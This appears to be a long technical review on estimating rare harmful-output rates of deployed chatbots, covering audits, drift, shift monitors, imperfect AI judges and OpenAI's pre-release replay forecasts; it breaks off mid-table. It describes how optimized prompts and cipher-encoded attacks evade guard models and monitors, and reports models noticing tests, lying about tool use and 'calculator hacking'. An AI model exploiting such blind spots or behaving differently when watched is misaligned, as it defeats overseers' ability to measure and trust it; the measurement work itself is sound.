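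This study measures content on Pinterest, where many people view the same item, so one label can cover thousands of views. A chatbot, by contrast, writes a new answer each time. Pinterest also keeps its prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how rare a violation the audit can measure. By the paper's planning formula, estimating the running example's R of 5 in 100 million to within 50% would take an effective sample of about 300 million labels. Even if concentrating labels on suspicious outputs reduced that by a factor of 11, the required 27 million would be 270 times the largest daily labeling budget in the paper.

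### Why an estimate ages

An audit uses real queries from users, unlike an estimate made before release, but it describes only the traffic of the period it covers. The mix of queries changes over time, and an update to the language model changes the harmful answers that the filter has to catch.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how a jailbreak detector's miss rate changed over time. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023, trained the detector on the first month, and then left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months. They assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, so the increase reflects the ordinary turnover of jailbreaks rather than deliberate evasion. Privacy restrictions prevented them from testing on providers' real traffic, so they built the dataset from public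 sources. The jailbreaks are three years old, so the size of the increase is weak evidence about current filters, but it shows that a low miss rate can rise substantially within months.

Gao and colleagues found a similar problem in six months of Pinterest data. When they set the threshold to pass the lower-scoring half of posts, a model they never retrained missed 21.69% of the low-quality posts on average. A model retrained monthly on a controlled mix of examples missed 13.29%. But a version retrained on its known errors missed 72% in the final month. Reviewers see nearly all the posts that the filter holds back but only an audited fraction of those it passes, so the known errors are a distorted sample of all errors.

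The audit's second model also becomes outdated, but this matters less because the weights depend on the selection probabilities, which remain known. In the Pinterest simulation, severely degraded scores widened the interval by 63% but left the estimate almost unbiased.

Drift also limits how far an operator can pool results from different days. In the example, suppose reviewers label 8,000 low-scoring outputs every day for 30 days and find nothing harmful. The upper limit for that group falls from 37,500 failures a day to about 1,250, but it now applies only to the month's average. If there were no failures for 27 days and then a new trick caused 10,000 a day for the last three, the average would be 1,000 a day. The month's 240,000 labels would have a 9% chance of including none of these failures.

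### What a shift alarm can and cannot show

Labels are expensive, so operators also watch for changes in the scores the filter already produces. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a monitor that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones. The monitor computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold that harmless traffic rarely reached in calibration.

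Leong ran the monitor 800 times, covering four safety classifiers and five kinds of shift. All 800 shifted streams eventually set off an alarm. A detection counted as valid if the alarm came after the shift began and a parallel stream without a shift set off no alarm, which happened in 694 runs (86.8%). In the other 106, the alarm came too early, the parallel stream also set one off, or both. With a window of 100 scores, valid alarms came about 40 inputs after the shift on average.

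The shifts in this experiment were very large. Each stream switched from 500 harmless prompts to 300 mostly harmful ones, so the 86.8% measures how well the monitor detects an obvious change in scores. Leong did not test whether it detects a fall in the classifier's accuracy. In a simulation with weaker shifts, the monitor detected 80% of shifts only when at least 20% of inputs came from the new source. A cumulative-sum detector, which adds up small deviations over time, could detect a share of 4% but needed about 930 inputs. Harm-seeking queries make up 0.01% of the running example's traffic, so even a tenfold increase would bring them to only 0.1%, far below both levels.

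Harmless traffic can set off the same alarm if it is varied enough. When Leong mixed ordinary chat with code and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

The monitor performed worst on inputs that fooled the classifier. Leong tested 22 harmful prompts with endings optimized to make one classifier score them as safe. The classifier scored most of them at about 0.01, much like harmless prompts, and its monitor failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs. An alarm may therefore mean that harmless usage has changed, that users are sending more harmful requests which the filter still blocks, or that misses have increased. Misses may also increase without triggering an alarm.

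A monitor can do better by searching the passed outputs for likely errors. Sandoval and Topcu used their probes to do this, with Llama Guard 3 as the filter. They gradually added harmful material from ten categories absent from the probes' training data. Their monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category made up 11.5% of the traffic. It also raised false alarms on 14 of 90 clean streams. Without new labels, averaging the probes' estimates gives the share of passed outputs that are harmful, but the result is reliable only while the probes remain calibrated to current traffic, and drift can break that calibration.

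Sandoval and Topcu therefore start labelling when an alarm is raised. In a separate set of 100 simulated episodes, updating only the probes with reviewers' labels restored the earlier performance in 79, and the median episode took 600 labels. When the researchers ran several campaigns in succession, two raised no alarm, so no audit followed and there were no labels to show whether those campaigns had done harm. An operator who audits only after alarms would have the same problem, and needs to label a random sample of passed outputs on days without alarms too, including outputs with the lowest scores.

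## How labelling errors limit the smallest rate that can be measured

The audits described so far assume that every label is correct. Most labels have to come from an automated judge, and its errors limit how small a rate an audit can measure.

### The false-alarm floor

Let p be the true rate of harmful outputs among those the judge reads, and q the rate the judge reports. The judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless outputs it passes, so its false alarm rate, f, is 1 − specificity. The reported rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

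q = sensitivity × p + f × (1 − p).

Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000. This is what it reports at different true rates:

| Harmful outputs per million | Flags per million | Correct flags per million | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,990 | 9,000 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1,899 | 900 | 47% |
| 100 | 1,090 | 90 | 8% |
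| 1 | 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.09% |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.045 | 0.0045% |

When the true rate is one in a million, the judge flags about one output in 1,000, and nearly every flag is false. The last row uses the running example's R of 5 in 100 million. This is 20 times lower than the rate in the row above, but the number of flags hardly changes. A judge that flagged one output in 1,000 at random would produce the same figure.

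False alarms can only raise the reported rate, so q divided by the sensitivity is still a valid upper limit on p. Here that limit is 1.1 in 1,000, which is too high to show that the true rate is one in a million. For most flags to be correct at that rate, f must be below about one in a million. By the rule of three, showing this requires checking 3 million harmless outputs without a false alarm.

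Guard models, the classifiers that services use as filters and researchers often use as judges, make far more errors than this on difficult material. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on answers from reasoning models. The best-balanced one missed 10.6% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 14.8% of the safe ones. Many of the prompts were attacks and 45% of the answers were unsafe, so false alarms should be rarer in ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues' filter flagged only 0.05% of live queries, but that is still 500 times a rate of one in a million.

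An unsafe prompt can cause a filter to flag a safe answer. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan et al., 2026) paired the same 250 safe answers with safe prompts and then with unsafe ones. With the unsafe prompts, the share of answers flagged rose by 21 percentage points for Llama Guard 3 and 42 points for Qwen3Guard. The share barely changed for two models that use a separate template for judging answers. In the running example, the model refuses about 99,000 harm-seeking queries a day. If Llama Guard 3's increase applied to those refusals, it would add about 20,000 false flags a day, compared with 50 real failures.

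### Correcting for known errors

If the tester knows the judge's error rates, solving the equation above for p removes the bias:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges. The numerator subtracts the false alarm rate from the reported rate, and dividing by the denominator scales the remainder up to allow for missed outputs. For the judge above, using exact figures, the numerator is 0.0010009 − 0.001 = 0.0000009, the denominator is 0.899, and the result is one in a million.

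The calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in one of them can be larger than the difference. Suppose the tester believes that f is 0.100%. If f is really 0.101%, the corrected rate is 12 in a million instead of 1 in a million. If f is really 0.099%, the corrected rate is minus 10 in a million.

The number of labels this takes follows from the variance. Let n be the number of outputs the judge has labelled, h the number of harmless outputs on which people have checked it, and J the denominator of the correction. For rare harms, leaving out a small term for uncertainty in the sensitivity,

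Var(p̂) ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + f(1 − f)/h] / J².

Estimating a rate of one in a million to within 50% would require h to be at least 19 billion. Without a judge, people could reach the same precision by labelling about 15 million randomly chosen outputs. Knowing f exactly would remove the second term, but the judge would still have to label 19 billion outputs, because chance variation in the number of false alarms would otherwise hide the real failures.

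Calibration sets are small in practice. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI peer reviewers, estimated specificity from 94 items, of which the judge got 91 right. The correction works only for reported rates above 3.2%, and the researchers set the corrected rate to zero for anything lower. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels for estimating specificity on one dataset, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a safety study, checked its judge against 100 hand-labelled answers, of which 38 were safe. Even a perfect score on those 38 would be consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 7.6%.

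Testers can save labels by measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them, but the rates may differ after the model or filter changes. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had the same judge grade two models' answers to biology questions, and J was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Fiedler also found that a correction based on shared error rates could confidently rank the worse of two models as the better one. An update to a deployed service's model or filter could raise f from 0.10% to 0.11%. With the old calibration, the failure rate would then appear to rise from one in a million to 112 in a million.

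A tester can also test only whether the rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds the uncertainty about the judge into the pass mark, so that a system whose rate exceeds the limit rarely passes. Suppose people have checked 10,000 harmless outputs, the judge wrongly flagged ten of them, and the limit is one in a million. If the judge then labels a million of the system's outputs, the system passes if less than about 0.048% are flagged. The judge would wrongly flag about 0.1% of outputs from a system that never failed, so even that system would not pass.

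### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines many machine labels with a few human ones without estimating sensitivity and specificity. It has three steps:

1. The judge labels a large sample, which gives the reported rate.
2. People label a small random sample that the judge has also labelled, and the tester calculates how much higher the judge's rate is than theirs.
3. The tester subtracts that difference from the reported rate.

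The result is unbiased however poor the judge is, but its variance can be large. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive this variance and prove that, with large samples, it is smaller than that of the Rogan–Gladen correction. But with the judge above and a true rate of one in a million, the variance is about 1,000 times what it would be using the human labels alone, because the human labels must now be used to estimate the false alarms as well as the failures, and there are 1,000 times as many false alarms.

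A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge's labels a weight λ, which the tester chooses to minimize the variance:

p̂ = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large sample − judge's rate on the human sample).

Setting λ to 0 removes the judge from the formula, so with the best λ the estimate is at least as precise as one from human labels alone. For rare harms, PPI++ can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most roughly the judge's sensitivity times the share of its flags that are correct. In the example, that is 0.9 × 0.0009, or less than 0.1%. If the false alarm rate were one in 10 million, it would be 81%. The method therefore works well when failures are common or false alarms are extremely rare.

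Other refinements give moderate gains. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, using human labels to restrict the error rates to plausible ranges. A version that also groups outputs by the judge's confidence reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. That gain is too small to make up for the shortfall in labels, which is a factor of 1,000 when the failure rate is one in a million.

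### Reviewing the flags

People can remove most false alarms by reading everything the judge flags. In the example, the judge flags about 1,001 of a million outputs, which one person could read in 17 hours at one a minute. This finds 0.9 failures on average. Finding 100 failures would take a year of full-time work to read about 111,000 flagged outputs, instead of all 111 million outputs.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms, each million outputs yields ten false failures along with the 0.9 real ones. The smallest measurable rate drops from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, which is still ten times the true rate. Several people therefore need to check the confirmed cases, which is practical because there are so few.

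Reviewing only flagged outputs leaves out the harmful ones the judge missed, so even perfect reviewers would estimate sensitivity × p rather than p. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports an extreme case in which the automated check on a food-ordering agent flagged none of 100 conversations, although people confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The judge's written comments described many such problems, but the check that produced the verdict did not use the judge's quality scores. With no flags, reviewers had nothing to review, and the Rogan–Gladen correction could not produce a rate above zero.

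Human readers also miss defects. Zhang and colleagues had two people read the same 80 conversations independently. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. They disagreed on eight other conversations, and in seven of those one reader had missed a genuine defect. More than one person should therefore read at least some of the random sample of unflagged outputs that an audit needs.

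Sending reviewers only the outputs the judge is unsure about would leave out its confident errors. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) tested Jev, a model that gives a probability of harm, on 267 harmful answers. Jev confidently passed 30 of them, or 11.2%. Two guard models, set to refer the same share of cases for a second opinion, had similar rates: Llama Guard 3 confidently passed 10.9% and WildGuard 12.4%. Requiring 99% confidence cut Jev's rate to 1.9%, but only by referring most of the cases.

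### Adding a second judge

A second judge is cheaper than a person. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and the tester counts only outputs that both flag. If their errors are independent, the false alarm rate falls from one in 1,000 to one in a million and the sensitivity falls to 81%. Almost half the remaining flags would then be correct.

If the errors have correlation ρ, the share of harmless outputs that both judges flag is

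f² + ρf(1 − f).

If the correlation ρ between the two judges' errors is only 0.2, both would wrongly flag about 200 in a million harmless outputs, instead of the one in a million expected if their errors were independent. The second judge would then remove about 80% of the first judge's false alarms rather than 99.9%.

Measured correlations are at least this high for many pairs. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared ten judges built from five open-weight models and found an average error correlation of 0.21. By the design effect formula used for clustered queries, the ten carry about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which are more capable than those five, had a correlation of 0.60 on safety data, making them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. On a general benchmark, pairs that combined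 a leading model with a smaller open-weight model had a correlation of only 0.07. All these judges chose the better of two answers, so the correlations may differ for judges that flag single outputs. The results still suggest that using models from different companies is not enough to make errors independent.

Panels also miss any harmful output that was missed when their cases were selected. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) sent each apparent jailbreak to five judges from different companies and counted it only if at least four agreed. This removes many false alarms, but the panel never reviewed the harmful answers that the initial judge had judged harmless.

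### When the judge and the filter miss the same outputs

In an audit of passed outputs, every harmful output the judge reviews is one the filter missed. The estimate therefore depends on the judge's sensitivity to those misses, which can be much lower than its sensitivity to harmful outputs in general. If the operator used the filter as the judge, with the same threshold, the operator would find no failures, whatever the true rate.

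Two different models can also miss some of the same harmful outputs. *Jev-as-a-Reward* reports that Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the 30 harmful answers that Jev confidently passed. If the two models' errors were independent, it would have missed about three. Suppose Jev is the filter, Llama Guard 3 is the judge, and the filter lets through the running example's 50 failures a day. Even without false alarms, the judge would find only about 25. Correcting for its 89% sensitivity on harmful answers in general would raise the estimate to only 28, and the filter's estimated miss rate would be too low by a similar factor.

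Models can share errors because they have the same base model, because they learned from the same labelled examples, or because some material is hard for all of them. When Wu and colleagues tested guard models on answers to prompts that attackers had disguised with ciphers or other encodings, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrongly flagged items, fell from 86% to 35% for one leading model and from 84% to 30% for another. An attacker who gets past one model this way will often get past the other.

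Agreement between the judge and the filter is weak evidence that an output is harmless. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that an agreement check cannot detect errors that models consistently share. Using a different type of judge may not solve this. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), general language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors on grading tasks, even when they used more reasoning. Some of those errors may reflect disagreement among the human graders.

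The judge can also share errors with the model that wrote the answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked a wrong answer as correct when they would have given it themselves. The paper recommends checking each pair of model and judge against known answers. For an output filter, the equivalent is to test the judge on harmful outputs that the filter has let through. Such examples are scarce, and if the judge catches 15 of 30, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 31% to 69%, so the corrected number of failures is uncertain by more than a factor of two.

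At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues keep the model that labels the audit separate from the models that enforce the rules, and they send a random subsample of each day's items to human reviewers. They describe the Rogan–Gladen correction as an option but prefer to leave the main figure uncorrected and track the labeller's error rates over time. This approach is reasonable for watching a trend, where a stable error matters less, but the uncorrected figure is still not an estimate of the true level.

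### Where to draw the line for harm

Judges sometimes disagree about what counts as harmful. An answer may describe a dangerous process vaguely, give one useful step out of ten, or repeat information found in any encyclopedia. Judges usually give such answers a score, and the tester counts a failure if the score passes a cut-off.

The choice of classifier can change the measured rate by more than a factor of ten. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports three success rates for the same 12 million answers to jailbreak attempts. One guard model flagged 4.4% as harmful, a stricter classifier flagged 0.3%, and both flagged 0.12%. If the two differed only in their cut-offs, the guard model would have flagged everything the stricter classifier did, and the overlap would also be 0.3%. So they must also differ in what they respond to.

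One such difference is between harmful wording and a completed harmful task. *Blind, Not Weak* used WildGuard as a filter but rejected it as a judge because it flagged answers that restated a dangerous request without carrying it out. A filter can reasonably block these answers, but counting them as failures overstates the harm. Chat models used as judges can err in the opposite direction. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with human votes on 596 answers. A dedicated classifier found 97% of the harmful ones, while three chat models found between 6% and 65%.

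Even when a model scores outputs on a numerical scale, there may be no cut-off that separates harmful outputs from safe ones. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three open models rated nearly every reply from a conversational AI at 4 or 5 out of 5 and caught between 0% and 2% of the safety failures. Moving the cut-off can't separate failures from safe replies that have the same scores.

For dangerous technical knowledge, a tester can compare each delivered answer with what the same model would write without safeguards. A rubric lists the important details in the unguarded answer, and the delivered answer counts as a failure if the share of those details it contains reaches a cut-off. If the rubric lists 20 details, an answer with six of them fails at a cut-off of 25% and passes at 50%. This bases the failure rate on how much help users received, but also makes it depend on the unguarded model. If that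 model gets a detail wrong, a delivered answer that repeats the mistake scores higher. If a newer model writes fuller unguarded answers, the same delivered answer scores lower.

A higher cut-off usually reduces both false alarms and the measured rate, and it makes the remaining failures easier to measure only if false alarms fall faster. The tester has to choose the cut-off before seeing the results, because a small change afterwards can make a system appear to meet its target. Reporting the rate at several cut-offs shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice. The red-team study with five judges did this for its voting rule, repeating its comparison of models at every threshold from one vote to five.

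## Predicting failure rates before release by replaying past conversations

An audit of live traffic can begin only after users are exposed to the system. Before release, the developer can take real conversations from the old model's logs, have the new model write the next answer, and count how often that answer is harmful. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared the method's forecasts with the rates that OpenAI measured after release.

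### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The developer draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, keeps everything up to and including each message, and discards the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next answer in an environment that resembles production.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer was not yet tracking.
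4. The developer adds any new kinds to the list, fixes the judge's instructions for each category, and records the share of answers that the judge flags. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, the same judge labels real traffic under the same instructions, and the developer compares the two rates.

If the developer also runs the new answers through the output filter, the share that are harmful and pass the filter estimates R. Without the filter, the replay estimates the average of g(x), the rate at which the model writes harmful answers. Recording both also gives the filter's miss rate on this model's answers to real queries. If the model wrote 80 harmful answers in a replay and the filter passed four, the miss rate would be 5%, with a 95% interval of 1.4% to 12.3%.

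The replay covers only one answer per conversation, because nobody knows how the user would have responded to it. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026: the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, checked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of self-harm, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing tool results.

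The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before any of them looked at the production results. They therefore made the final forecasts without knowing the outcome, but not entirely before release.

### How close the forecasts came

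These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in flagged answers per 100,000:

| Category | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
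| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast across the releases was off by a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were roughly ten times larger. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

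Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because some categories are always much more common than others, which any sensible forecast will reflect. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

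The researchers had registered the hypothesis that replay would beat that simple alternative, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66). Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average. The test scores each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed counts, so the result depended largely on common misbehaviour, namely fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking. It is weak evidence about the rarest categories.

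Replay did better where the rate changed substantially. It predicted the new rate more accurately than the previous model's rate did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A developer would most like to be warned about large changes, but learns which categories changed that much only after release.

The researchers also compared replay with an existing OpenAI test that uses prompts selected because earlier models had misbehaved on them. Among 13 large changes in harmful content over the three releases, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the selected prompts in 7. Three of the six wrong predictions from the selected prompts concerned extremism, where the test recorded no failures for any of the models and so predicted no change. Replay predicted all three correctly, but each predicted change was only about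 0.5 per 100,000, or roughly one flagged answer in a sample of 200,000. Without extremism, replay was correct in 9 of 10 cases and the selected prompts in 7. Replay is probably better at predicting direction, but 13 cases are too few to show by how much.

The errors for GPT-5.4 were also mostly in the unsafe direction, with forecasts too low in 8 of the 11 harmful-content categories and too high in two. The 11 forecasts add up to 222 per 100,000, but the actual total was 312. A developer with a limit of 250 would have wrongly expected the release to meet it.

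A forecast can also match the later measurement while both are far from the true rate, because both include the same judge's false alarms. One false alarm per 100,000 answers would make up most of the forecast of 1.3 for extremism.

### Changed conversations and an unfaithful copy

A forecast can be wrong because users send the new model different queries, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions under which the model runs in production. Williams and colleagues separated these two errors by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations that users had held with GPT-5.4 itself. The overall error is then a product of two ratios:

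forecast / actual rate = (rate on GPT-5.2 conversations / rate on GPT-5.4 conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4 conversations / actual rate).

The first ratio compares rates from replays with the same model and environment, so any difference must come from the conversations. The second compares a replay with production for the same model and kind of conversation, which isolates the error from the copied environment. The two errors can partly cancel if one raises the forecast and the other lowers it.

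Differences between the copied environment and the original caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the answers with different software from the production service, a problem they have since fixed. Tools are harder to copy, because a web search or a file may return something different from what it returned in the original conversation.

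This is fairly good news for the method, since engineers can improve a copy more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But the comparison covers only one release, and people used the new model much as they had used the old one. Williams and colleagues caution that the comparison is not evidence about releases that give users major new abilities.

The failure rate for a typical category varied more from week to week within a single deployment than from one model to the next, though the largest changes came with new models. Updates to the service's standing instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. The researchers had sampled conversations from long periods and now think that using only the most recent ones might have reduced the prediction error.

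A developer can check the copied environment before release by replaying the old model on its own conversations and comparing the resulting failure rates with its known rates in production. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports such a check on GPT-5.5, in which the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

OpenAI also now makes its forecast by replaying the same conversations with the old and new models and reporting the difference between them, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. Using this method, it predicted that flagged sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers. The comparison would still miss an error that affects only the new model, which can happen if that model has learned to misuse a tool that the replay reproduces poorly.

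The simulation had changed so much since the previous release that OpenAI could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against production. As of July 2026, OpenAI had therefore scored blind forecasts only for GPT-5.4.

### Replaying agents that use tools

Copying the environment is hardest for agents, which may call hundreds of tools in one task. An unreleased model can't safely repeat those calls on live systems, because it could delete or leak data. Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the tools' replies instead. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

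To measure realism, the researchers showed a third model the real continuation of a task and a simulated one, and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra information. The share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies, and read-only versions of network services. For two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the share was about 42%, so the simulations were still convincing but slightly easier to identify.

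### Tests that models recognise as tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, which would make the measured failure rate too low. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from six groups of conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

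Remarks about being tested for alignment appeared in the model's written reasoning in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replayed ones, and 26.8% of tests designed to reveal scheming. By these measures, replay comes much closer to real use than those tests do. But the experiment replayed GPT-5.2 on its own conversations, so it doesn't show whether a new model would notice that a different model had written the earlier answers.

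Results for a later model are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal Codex tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so part of the gap may reflect differences between models rather than flaws in the replay. OpenAI therefore relies more on the test in which a model tries to pick out the real session.

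In the same replay, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Astra's advantage stayed about the same when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had shown awareness of being tested. This makes it less likely that awareness explains the difference, but doesn't rule out awareness that is missing from a model's written reasoning. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra in artificial scenarios, found remarks about being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

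### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers cannot use OpenAI's logs, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested this by replaying about 100,000 WildChat conversations with five OpenAI models and comparing the forecast rates for 19 categories with production rates. It found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the actual rate. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 would usually mean an actual rate between about 1 and 110 per 100,000.

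That range is wide, but failure rates across categories span four orders of magnitude, so the forecasts still help separate common failures from rare ones. Average errors were smaller. In Williams and colleagues' comparison across three models, WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, and forecasts from recent production data by 1.75. WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

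The forecasts were much worse for six categories of behaviour connected with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished work, where errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, so they offer few occasions for such behaviour. Outsiders also can't see a model's private reasoning, which the judge used to detect deception. Hiding the reasoning from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled it for concealed uncertainty.

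Sheahan and Carroll ran both the replays and the production measurements with OpenAI's full set of safety layers, so their results describe the deployed system rather than the model alone. Other OpenAI forecasts leave those layers out. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that 0.056% of the model's answers would violate the harassment policy and adds that the production rate should be lower because other safeguards also operate.

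However, a forecast for the model alone is not always a safe upper limit. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI used the same approach to predict that 99.9534% of its answers would comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000. The rate measured in production was 63 per 100,000. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different versions of the process, but an error in the replay can evidently outweigh the reduction expected from other safeguards.

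### Failures too rare or too new to replay

Replay is a form of naive sampling, so the number of conversations limits how rare a failure it can detect. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered the prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than 0.00286% of production answers. This was the lowest rate they could expect to notice with about 700,000 conversations, assuming that their audit would find any behaviour that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Even with ten new kinds of behaviour, the overall risk of missing any of them would stay below 5%.

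The audit found nothing new, but at a billion queries a day, a behaviour just below the threshold would still occur almost 29,000 times. The assumption about the audit also has little support. The main evidence is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but calculator hacking was fairly common.

For categories that the developer already tracks, OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages, or 5,000 a day at the same volume. The running example's R of 5 in 100 million is 100 times lower. Replaying 200,000 of its queries would produce an average of 0.2 harmful answers, of which 0.01 would get past the filter. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the developer would have to replay 60 million queries.

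Williams and colleagues suggest weighting the replay towards conversations that are likely to go wrong, as in a weighted audit. If the developer could pick out the example's harm-seeking queries, replaying 6,000 of them would give the same 95% chance of seeing a failure, but would miss failures that begin with ordinary queries.

No weighting can recover queries missing from the logs. The study included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from businesses and outside software. People who intend to misuse a model may well prefer the channels it left out.

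The attacks in the logs were also aimed at the old system. When an attacker rewords a request after a refusal, the new wording responds to what the old model or filter blocked, and the new system may block something else. Replay shows how the new system handles that message but not what the attacker would try next. The old logs will probably contain no example of a jailbreak that works only on the new model, however many conversations the developer replays.

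## Why failures of the model and its filters cannot be treated as independent

Few replayed conversations end in a harmful answer that the filter misses, so a developer may prefer to measure the two parts of R separately. One test measures how often the model writes harmful answers, and another measures the filter's miss rate. Both rates are much larger than R and easier to measure. Multiplying them gives R only if the queries that draw harmful answers from the model are no harder for the filter than other queries.

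### What multiplying the averages leaves out

Let E stand for an average over queries. The covariance of g and m shows whether they tend to be high on the same queries:

Cov(g, m) = E[(g − E[g]) × (m − E[m])].

Multiplying out the brackets gives E[gm] − E[g]E[m], so

E[gm] = E[g] × E[m] + Cov(g, m).

The left side is the true failure rate. It equals the product of the averages only if the covariance is zero.

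Suppose a service receives 100,000 harmful requests a day. The model and the filter both handle 99% of them well and the other 1% badly:

| Requests | Number per day | g | m | Harmful answers | Harmful answers that reach users |
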